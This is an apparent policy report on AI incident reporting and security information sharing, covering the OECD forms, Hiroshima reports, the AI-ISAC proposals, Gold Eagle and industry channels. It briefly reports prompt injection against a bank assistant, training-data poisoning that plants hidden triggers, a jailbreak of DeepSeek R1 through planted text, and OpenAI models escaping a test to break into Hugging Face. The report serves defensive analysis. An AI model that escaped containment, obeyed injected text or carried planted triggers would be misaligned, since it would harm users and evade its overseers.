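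Anyone could use the form, including developers, users, people harmed by an AI system and outsiders who know about the case. Some questions offer a list of answers to make reports from different countries easier to compare, while others allow free text. The seven criteria marked with an asterisk below are mandatory.

| Group | Criteria | Most useful to a security team |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title\*; description\*; how the AI system relates to the incident\*; submitter\*; supporting material\*; date; country; system name and version; developer or deployer | The name and version, to check whether the team uses the same system |
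| Harm details (4) | Severity\*; type of harm\*; amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use | Wrongful use, which can help distinguish an attack from a malfunction |
| People and planet (3) | Those affected; effects on human rights; relevant AI principles | Those affected |
| Economic context (4) | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | The business function, to find similar uses in its own company |
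| Data and input (1) | Any link to training data | Signs of data poisoning |
| AI model (3) | Any link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems | Whether the fault lies in a model that other companies share |
| Task and output (2) | Task; level of autonomy | How far the system could act without approval |
| Other information (3) | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information | The steps to reproduce it, to test its own system, and the action taken |

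Nearly everything in the last column is optional. A report could meet the minimum requirements without naming the AI product, its version or a way to reproduce the problem. That may be enough for an official counting types of harm, but another bank could not use the report to check whether it had the same weakness. Perset and colleagues wrote the framework mainly for policymakers, and it gives no guidance on preventing or correcting incidents.

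The form also has no field for threat indicators, or for the tools and permissions an AI agent had. A submitter could describe these in free text, but a security system would need them in another format. None of the 29 criteria covers how widely a report may circulate, whereas ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol to specify this for their warnings. If the bank gave steps to reproduce an unfixed weakness and the OECD published them in AIM, attackers could use them too.

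A government or other body could solve some of these problems in its own version. Perset and colleagues allow others to make more criteria mandatory, and they specify what a report should contain but not what system receives it. An authority could therefore require the product's name and keep the technical details confidential.

#### Who collects reports with it?

No organisation appears to be collecting first-hand reports with the framework yet. The OECD applies some of the criteria to news stories in AIM, but its software assigns these labels. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to try the form, and saw open submissions to AIM as the form's main test. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* also describes submissions from many kinds of contributors as a future addition to AIM. Open submissions have yet to begin, 21 months after the framework was published in March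 2025.

Some companies have to report AI incidents to authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that in May 2026 only the EU and California had laws specifically on reporting AI incidents, and that New York's was due to take effect in 2027. The EU's rules cover high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. The California and New York laws apply only to a handful of leading developers and do not require publication either.

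More governments may soon need a form for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, Australia announced an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reports. If Australia and other countries design their own forms first, the OECD will find it harder to make their reports comparable.

### What media coverage can measure

Until first-hand reports arrive, the OECD has to study trends through press coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), published on 16 February, sorts reports in AIM into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, synthetic media such as deepfakes, child safety, privacy and health. Over time, some themes took a larger share of coverage, some took a smaller one, and others received attention only intermittently.

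A theme's share of reports can fall even as the number of reports about it rises. For example, if AIM had 20 reports of cyberattacks out of 200 in one month and 30 out of 400 a year later, the number would have risen by half while the share fell from 10% to 7.5%. The OECD's analysis can therefore show how press attention shifts between cyberattacks and other harms, but not whether attacks are becoming more common. According to NRAT, Ukraine's repository of academic texts, the paper treats media reports and court cases as indirect signs that give only a partial picture.

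The same problem affects the total incident count. The OECD has described the growth in AI incidents as exponential, but according to AIM's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if journalists are writing much more about AI overall.

#### Why the count differs from the number of incidents

Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of reported incidents depends on how often people report harm, how widely they use AI and how often each use causes harm. If twice as many banks introduced AI assistants that were just as safe as before, the number of incidents would roughly double. Dividing incidents by the amount of use would show that the risk per use had not changed, but companies seldom publish usage figures.

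Many incidents never enter the count. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and a database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. The losses multiply, so if half of the remaining cases were lost at each stage, only one in 64 would be left. The bank's finding would pass the first three stages, but the bank would then report it to FS-ISAC and the press would not hear of it.

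News-based databases are especially likely to miss security findings. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, argues that these databases tend to miss technical incidents because they favour novel or emotional stories and those involving obvious harm. Small incidents can still be included if somebody makes them public. In November 2026, the OECD's incident monitor, AIM, included a case in which Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which were later recovered.

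AIM can also overcount incidents, both by splitting one event into several entries and by including general articles about trends or possible weaknesses. In early December 2026 it had two entries, both from 4 December, about a fall in Bitcoin's price that investors blamed partly on AI. These errors can carry over into research. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) studies how organisations respond to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from three databases, 7,027 of them from AIM.

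#### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

Mengesha and colleagues compared AIM with the AI Incident Database. AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database, which counts near misses as incidents, had 1,460 incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the 362 that the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

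Much of the difference comes from how the two databases collect reports. AIM's software searches news in many languages. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, and its editors decide which to include. It has received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Stanford HAI considers the AI Incident Database's records higher quality than AIM's, but finds that the manual process is slower and favours English-language media.

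The smaller total is no better an estimate of how often AI causes harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the AI Incident Database is not a representative sample, because it relies on the media and receives only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report. The number of cases each entry represents also varies greatly. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 about conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some described a single person, but others drew on broader evidence, and together the 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

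Mengesha and colleagues still consider the databases useful for estimating a minimum number of incidents. They argue that so many incidents go unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably understates most kinds of harm. This is a reasonable assumption for common harms such as AI-enabled fraud, but less safe for rare, heavily publicised events such as an agent escaping from a test, where five entries for one break-in could inflate the total. To count those events, a researcher would need to read the entries and merge the duplicates first.

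## What do AI developers tell the OECD about their own security?

AIM depends on journalists, but the OECD also gets information directly from AI developers through the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers explain how they test their systems, deal with reported weaknesses and share what they learn, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

### The code of conduct and the questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and its leaders agreed on the resulting framework on 30 October that year, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The framework included the voluntary code of conduct, whose 11 actions cover areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains.

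The code had no way to show whether anyone followed it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that year and launched it on 7 February 2025.

Some of the companies that answer the questions also helped develop them. The OECD names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and Salesforce as contributors to the first version. Microsoft has said it contributed to the task force behind the second, according to IT Brief UK. The companies' help probably made the questions easier to answer, but it also gave them a say in what they would have to disclose.

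The OECD first invited reports from developers in jurisdictions that adhere to its AI principles. Version 2.0, which it launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, is also meant for companies that build applications on other companies' models and for those that only use AI, according to the OECD (2026). A bank that bought its AI assistant from a supplier could therefore submit its own report.

#### What the OECD checks

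Participants must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report at least once every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that each participant is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true.

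The OECD also makes companies responsible for removing confidential information before they submit their answers. Unlike ISAC members, who can use TLP labels, these companies cannot limit who reads what they submit, so they have good reason to leave out any detail that would help an attacker.

The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, for acting in a way that does not match its report, or for going more than a year without submitting a new one. It can also ask for supporting information, which it will not publish. But OECD staff do not check the substance of the answers, so they would probably learn of a false one only if a journalist, regulator or employee exposed it.

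### The questions about security

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had companies answer almost every question in their own words. The one yes-or-no question on incidents was whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Version 2.0 combines lists of options with written answers and covers security in more detail.

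| Subject | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | How the organisation tests its systems, and when it does so in secure environments | Also which protections it uses during tests, such as network isolation, limits on internet access and measures to contain prompt injection |
| Reports from outsiders | Whether third parties can report weaknesses, and whether the organisation rewards them | Also which groups can report, and where to send a report |
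| Incidents | Whether the organisation records what it did about reported incidents | Also how it uses incident reports, including other organisations', to update its risk assessments and correct problems |
| Sharing | How it shares vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others | Whether it shares publicly, through confidential partnerships or with regulators, and what type of information |
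| AI agents | No separate question | Limits on what agents can do, human approval, monitoring and logs |

The sharing questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* do not mention ISACs. A bank that sends attack reports to FS-ISAC every week and a software firm that attends an annual trade conference could both tick "industry partners or industry fora". The OECD asks what type of information a company shares, but not how often or with which organisation. A company can name its ISAC in a written answer.

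Companies can also say that they report to the OECD's own incident work, which is listed as one of the examples of "multi-stakeholder initiatives", but AIM does not yet accept their reports.

### What five companies answered

Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and NTT, a Japanese telecommunications group, each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025, and Amazon published one that October. All five answered the first version of the questionnaire, and all except Amazon published new reports on 2 October 2026.

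The companies often mention red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Three companies also name the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, as a place to share information.

| Company | Testing and outside reports | Partners it names for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A red team independent of product teams; bug bounties for AI products | Frontier Model Forum; the Microsoft Active Protections Program, its own scheme for sharing vulnerabilities |
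| OpenAI | External red teamers; a bug bounty; yearly independent security audits | None in its main answer on sharing, which refers to "industry groups" and others |
| Anthropic | Mostly references to its own website | Frontier Model Forum |
| Amazon | Automated tests; internal and external red teams; bug bounties | Frontier Model Forum; Partnership on AI; the US standards agency NIST |
| NTT | Outside red teams for language models offered to the public; no bug bounty | None; it refers to government, industry, academia and other AI providers |

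None of the five developers names an ISAC in its answers about sharing vulnerabilities and incidents, though they may still take part in ISACs. NTT announced in September 2025, five months after its report to the OECD, that it had joined the US Communications ISAC (NTT, 2025). The questionnaire did not ask about membership of particular bodies, and a company's AI policy staff may not think to mention an ISAC that its network security team deals with.

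#### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft comes closest to sharing actual findings. It reports that malicious use was involved in every serious AI incident it handled in 2024, and that none resulted from a malfunction or ordinary use. Attackers often exploited differences between the safety systems of AI products. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens cases for its other services that use similar models so their teams can check whether they are affected.

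Microsoft also describes a criminal group that used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access to them. Microsoft cut off the group's access, took legal action and seized a website. Another company could learn from this to look for stolen credentials, but it would need threat indicators from elsewhere to search for this group. The lesson about malfunctions seems less reliable now, because it covers only one company in 2024 and no outside attacker was directing the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

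OpenAI says that more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before its release. In its answer, OpenAI does not say how many weaknesses they found, but refers readers to GPT-4o's system card, a public document about the model's abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI's answer about secure test environments mentions restricted access, audit logs and monitoring, but not whether the environments were cut off from the internet. Its models escaped from a test 15 months after it gave that answer. The answer may have been accurate at the time, but a reader could not have used it to judge the risk of an escape. The question in version 2.0 about network isolation and internet access is much closer to what that reader would need to know.

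#### Anthropic, Amazon and NTT

Anthropic answers most of the security questions by directing readers to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website. Anthropic can change those pages at any time, so the answers on the OECD's website are not a lasting record of what the company did in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies, found no information on an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents.

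Amazon's answers focus on its Nova models. It reports that its automated defences detect and mitigate millions of threats a day, but it does not separate attacks on AI systems from other threats. It also says it shares threat information with other providers and government agencies. It answers the main question about sharing vulnerabilities and incidents in general terms and refers readers to other documents for details.

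NTT is more open about what it lacks. It says rewards for finding weaknesses could be effective, but it had not introduced them. It was still planning help desks where users of some of its AI systems could report unexpected behaviour, and had not decided whether to check those systems regularly for vulnerabilities. A customer could learn more from these admissions than from a general assurance that security is a priority. On sharing, however, NTT gives the same one-sentence answer to two different questions.

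### Who reports and who does not

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, 16 of which appear to have reported in both years. The 19 newcomers in 2026 include the Canadian AI developer Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP. Participants range from Microsoft to a preparatory school in Korea, so the total is a poor measure of how much advanced AI development the reports cover.

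Meta, xAI, Apple and Nvidia had not published reports, and neither had any Chinese AI laboratory. The French developer Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use the new version, but six months later it had no report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had made the same pledge but had only their 2025 reports, which were all more than a year old. The OECD's rules allowed it to remove these three companies as participants, but their old reports were still available.

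### The OECD's own analysis

In September 2025 the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It covers Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and NTT, but not Amazon, whose report came a month later.

Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand how a model behaves. According to the OECD (2025), larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in their contracts with clients. A client may learn about a weakness that way, but other companies in its sector will not unless somebody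 passes the information on.

The OECD also found that developers increasingly recognise the importance of sharing information about risk management. This is evidence of what companies consider important, or think they should say is important, but it does not show that they share more findings than before.

The difference between large and small firms should also be treated with caution, because the analysis relies on companies' own accounts. A large company can have policy staff spend weeks on its answers, while a small one may do good security work and describe it in a paragraph. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of 10 pages from the Japanese AI company ABEJA, 18 from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes part of the wide variation in the answers to the unstructured form.

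The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis. With the new lists of options, it can count how many companies use a given protection without interpreting each company's prose.

### How useful are the reports?

Supporters of the framework value having companies in many countries answer the same questions in public. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose frameworks gradually became common points of reference. Participation is fairly easy. Companies can save their answers and return later, and version 2.0 lets them concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The OECD designed it partly for small and medium-sized firms.

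Companies may benefit even if few outsiders read their reports. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants told the OECD's partners in Japan about several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues also found that companies benefited internally from documenting their practices. A company that has to explain how it handles weaknesses reported by outsiders may discover that nobody is responsible for doing so. But most of this evidence comes from companies that chose to take part, and they were probably the most likely to find it worthwhile.

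The reports are difficult to compare, even though they answer common questions. Bogen and colleagues found that the first version's flexibility caused this difficulty, though it also attracted a wide range of participants. They also found that it left unclear who should read the reports and for what purpose. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), from the University of Tokyo's EMA Lab, draws on interviews with 12 of the companies that reported. It recommends making the reports more comparable while keeping some flexibility.

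Version 2.0 goes some way towards that, and its better structure makes companies' claims easier to compare. But a ticked box can be as uninformative as a vague paragraph. Two companies could both select "internal red teaming" when one has a permanent team of specialists and the other asked two engineers to spend an afternoon on it. The written answers may show the difference, but the OECD still does not verify them, so outside checks would be needed to compare what companies actually do.

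The more basic limitation for a security team is that the OECD asks about processes, so a company can answer every question fully without disclosing a single weakness. Suppose the bank whose assistant obeyed hidden instructions looked up its supplier's report. It could learn where to report the problem and whether the supplier says it tests for prompt injection, and it could ask the supplier more specific questions before renewing the contract. To find out whether the same hidden text still worked, the bank would have to test the assistant or hear from someone who had.

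## Does AI need an ISAC of its own?

The developer of the model inside the bank's assistant is best placed to test the assistant. It may see the same hidden text in traffic from many customers, and it may know whether a newer version of the model ignores that text. But FS-ISAC keeps technology vendors off its main sharing platform, and banks seldom know much about how a developer trained its model. In July 2025 the US government proposed a new centre, the AI-ISAC, to include AI companies in threat information sharing. The centre does not appear to have opened. The government has since built a clearinghouse for software flaws, and AI developers and other technology companies have been working on their own channels.

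### What happened to the government's AI-ISAC

The Trump administration proposed the AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre would share information about AI security threats across all the critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

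CISA gave its fullest public account of the centre on 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then the agency's head of cybersecurity, spoke at a technology industry event in Washington. He said that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was passing between agencies, that officials had "a couple of different options", and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that, more than six months after the plan, officials were still discussing how far government or industry should lead the centre.

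Andersen was also worried about duplication. The government did not want to build something too similar to what companies already had, or to have companies set up a parallel group later because the official one had disappointed them. These worries conflict because waiting makes it easier to see what companies need but also gives them time to build the parallel group.

No official update seems to have followed. In July 2026, the newest story on the AI-ISAC page of CyberScoop, which covers cybersecurity policy, was still its report of Andersen's talk. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and security does not mention the centre. Andersen was CISA's acting director by August, so a lack of access to the agency's leadership is unlikely to explain the lack of updates. The memo may still be circulating, but companies have no government AI-ISAC to join.

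#### The private AI-ISAC in Florida

A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC. It announced its launch on 22 October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). The International Association of Certified ISAOs hosts it. An ISAO, or information sharing and analysis organisation, does the same kind of work as an ISAC but does not have to serve a particular sector.

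The private AI-ISAC's name and its address at NASA's Kennedy Space Center could easily lead a company to mistake it for the government's centre. Two former DHS staff spoke at its launch webinar, but the announcement does not describe it as the centre in the AI Action Plan, and Andersen was still talking about a draft memo more than three months later. The private body promises round-the-clock monitoring and a secure system for exchanging intelligence between sectors. Its announcement names no member companies, so it does not show whether any leading AI developer takes part. Without developers, the body could tell a bank little more about a model than the bank could learn from its own ISAC.

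### The 2026 executive order and Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the help of the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse has to keep organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, find and confirm flaws, decide which ones matter most, and help distribute the patches.

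Other parts of the order involve sharing. Officials must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and may share the results with developers. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. CISA must help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including those models where appropriate.

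The order has no provision for companies to warn each other about prompt injection, poisoned training data or an AI agent that misbehaves. Its clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities. If the bank's assistant leaked data because of a bug in the program that connects it to the email system, the clearinghouse might handle the bug, but it probably wouldn't cover a leak that happened because the model followed instructions it should have ignored.

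#### How the clearinghouse works

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. Officials planned to use the leading developers' models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how Gold Eagle then handles a report. Gold Eagle takes in findings made with AI, checks that they are real and removes duplicates. It passes them to the software's makers through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. It also sends confirmed information to federal agencies and infrastructure operators. Companies that find a flaw by ordinary means should keep using VINCE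 directly, and a company under attack should use the existing channels for reporting incidents.

The need for something like this is fairly clear. Jack Cable, who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told a House subcommittee in June that software makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos and disclosed (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). That leaves about 1,400 known flaws open. More scanning will not help much if nobody has time to repair what it finds, so the most useful part of Gold Eagle may be the ranking.

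Outside experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, but expected that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026). At the launch, officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's other programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A list of unrepaired flaws in hospital and power company software would be very valuable to an attacker. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the system will succeed only if companies trust it.

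The group's membership is also unclear. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said it included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to join.

Existing ISACs can share Gold Eagle's output with their sectors, and at least one began by sharing news of the launch. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reached water utilities two days after the announcement, with a label that allowed them to share it with anyone.

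### The White House AI task force

In the autumn, Trump added an AI task force led by Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, it formed three subcommittees: one to work with the companies that run infrastructure, one for incident reporting and response, and one for law enforcement. The first two cover much of what an AI-ISAC would do.

CISA has been missing from the public discussion of this group. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in October, and it was still absent a month later. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency has run sharing programmes with these companies for years, and Trump's June order gives it a part in Gold Eagle. It may be contributing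 to the task force in private. But a power company that wants to report an attack needs to know whom to call, and that is less clear when a new group does not mention the usual agency.

On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. This account comes from Reuters via EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force adopted no rule at the meeting and did not say who would receive the reports.

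Operators already have several places to report AI security findings. A bank can report to FS-ISAC, to the FBI, or to CISA under CISA's AI playbook. A separate AI ISAC would help only if it offered something they don't, such as an analyst who can work out from a bank's logs whether an attacker used an AI agent.

### What AI developers already use

#### The Frontier Model Forum

Six AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share information through the Frontier Model Forum rather than waiting for the government. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement covering vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to manipulate or break into the models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

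Some findings are useful almost only to companies like these. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told the House subcommittee about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one against its developer's terms. The copy gains many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. A developer that notices thousands of suspicious accounts collecting answers could describe the pattern to its competitors, who could look for it in their own traffic, but a hospital would have no use for the warning.

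Meserole said the members also have separate agreements with government agencies. He suggested strengthening these channels and the existing ISACs, and asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export controls. He gave no figures in his opening statement for how much the members share. The Forum is an industry body describing its own arrangement, so his testimony shows that the channel exists but is weak evidence that it works well.

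The Forum's small membership excludes xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, although companies in many sectors use models from some of them. It also excludes banks and hospitals. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a hidden-text attack, a bank would benefit only if one of the two companies changed its model or told its customers.

#### MITRE's AI incident sharing

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, opened a different kind of channel in October 2024. Organisations send MITRE accounts of incidents involving AI systems they operate. MITRE removes the details that would identify them and shares the rest with a trusted group of contributors. More than 15 organisations worked with MITRE on the project, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC.

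This arrangement suits the bank better than the Forum does, because organisations that use AI can contribute. MITRE's analysts can also match an incident to a known technique in ATLAS, which lets them describe it in terms that other security teams recognise. But MITRE learns only what a contributor knows. The bank could supply the email and the logs, but probably only the developer would know why the model followed the hidden text.

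#### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

Over 120 technology organisations proposed a third channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The organisations belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia leads. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, argued that companies usually investigate AI incidents internally and that others never learn from them. It said there was no widely adopted way to share such failures in confidence.

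Muncaster (2026) describes the draft SAFE proposal in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and affected organisations would get prompt notice. Reviewers would then examine the whole system around the model: its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. The exchange could publish the results as tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other companies to reuse. No single vendor could control its findings.

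This channel comes closest to what defenders need when an agent causes harm without an attacker. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable. A reusable test would help the bank more than a written account, because its engineers could run it on their own assistant the same day.

All of this was a draft in August, and the backers had asked the wider community to help write the rules. They had not yet settled who would pay for the reviews or what would persuade a developer to open its systems to reviewers its competitors had helped choose. Independent governance should make that easier, but the developer will still worry about what the reviewers might see.

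| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Model vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | Other developers; most companies that use AI |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Organisations that MITRE accepts as contributors | Anonymised incidents involving AI systems in use | Organisations outside the trusted group |
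| SAFE (proposed) | More than 120 technology organisations back it | Incidents, near misses, reusable tests and settings | Not yet settled |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, infrastructure operators, AI and software developers, mostly unnamed | Software flaws found with AI, and patches | Incidents and weaknesses that lie in a model's behaviour |

### How highly experts rank information sharing

AI security specialists broadly agree that sharing deserves more effort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts what the field should work on first. "Advance information and incident sharing" came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness, where a public library of security tools and guidance came first.

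The researchers first interviewed senior figures in AI, cybersecurity and government. They then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined the list of priorities and rated each one. The importance score is the average of those ratings. Seven other experts judged how hard each priority would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. Effort includes both money and the difficulty of getting organisations to cooperate.

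Sharing could therefore have dropped from second place to sixth because it is hard to organise, because others are already working on it, or both. The AI-ISAC's slow progress makes the first explanation plausible. But with only 14 people scoring, replacing one or two participants could have moved a priority several places, so the exact rank means little. It is safer to conclude that a small group of well-informed people put sharing near the top.

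Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and helped design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research institute where several of the other researchers work, told its reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone. The researchers' disclosure does not include information sharing among the recommendations that match Irregular's business, so the ranking of information sharing is less open to suspicion of bias than some of the others.

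The experts scored trusted systems for sharing information between AI laboratories, other companies and government. Their ranking supports having such systems, but an AI-ISAC, an improved IT-ISAC or SAFE could each arguably provide one.

### Four ways to organise sharing

Any arrangement needs expertise on models, so that somebody can explain why an attack worked and which versions it affects. It also needs to reach the organisations that use those models, many of which have few security staff. Meserole warned that water utilities, hospitals and local governments that were once too small to interest attackers may now be worth attacking, because AI reduces the work involved. Many users also cannot be expected to find weaknesses by themselves. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools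 before using them.

#### A new centre for developers, cloud companies and agencies

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that DHS set up an AI-ISAC in which the leading developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. They are mainly concerned with secret tampering. An attacker can put malicious text on public websites, and a model trained on it may misbehave whenever it meets a certain phrase. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 such documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories from which the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew training data. Users could then get past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model.

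Text planted in training data is the strongest argument for a separate centre. Several developers may have collected the same planted text, and each could remove it before training its next model if somebody told them where to look. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign state planted the text, which a developer could not easily find out. A bank has no way to act on either piece of information. Cloud companies would also be natural members, since they run models for thousands of customers and may see the same attack in many accounts.

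The centre would be weaker at distributing warnings. In the version that Cybersecurity Dive describes, AI companies would brief the government and agencies would alert everybody else. Government warnings can already be slow, and an extra step through Washington could make an urgent one useless. The centre would do better to send its warnings straight to the sector ISACs. The government's version would also rely on voluntary sharing under the 2015 sharing law, as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes, so it would receive only what companies are willing to disclose.

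#### The existing ISACs

IT-ISAC argues that the government does not need a new centre. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, it says, and nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or malicious software. An ISAC should look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. If agencies have intelligence about AI threats, they can already give it to ISACs through trusted channels. Each sector's ISAC also knows how its members work and can adapt a warning to them.

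Existing ISACs have a strong advantage in reach, because a new centre would need years to build a membership as large as FS-ISAC's. They also seem well suited to handling AI-enabled attacks. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when criminals use AI, though he left open the possibility that AI changes the threat more fundamentally.

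IT-ISAC's comparison fits attacks on AI systems less well. Phishing is a method that criminals use against a bank, while a language model is a product that the bank depends on and that only its developer fully understands. An ISAC can tell its members that a certain model follows instructions in hidden text, but it needs the developer's help to explain why or to say whether the next version will fix the problem.

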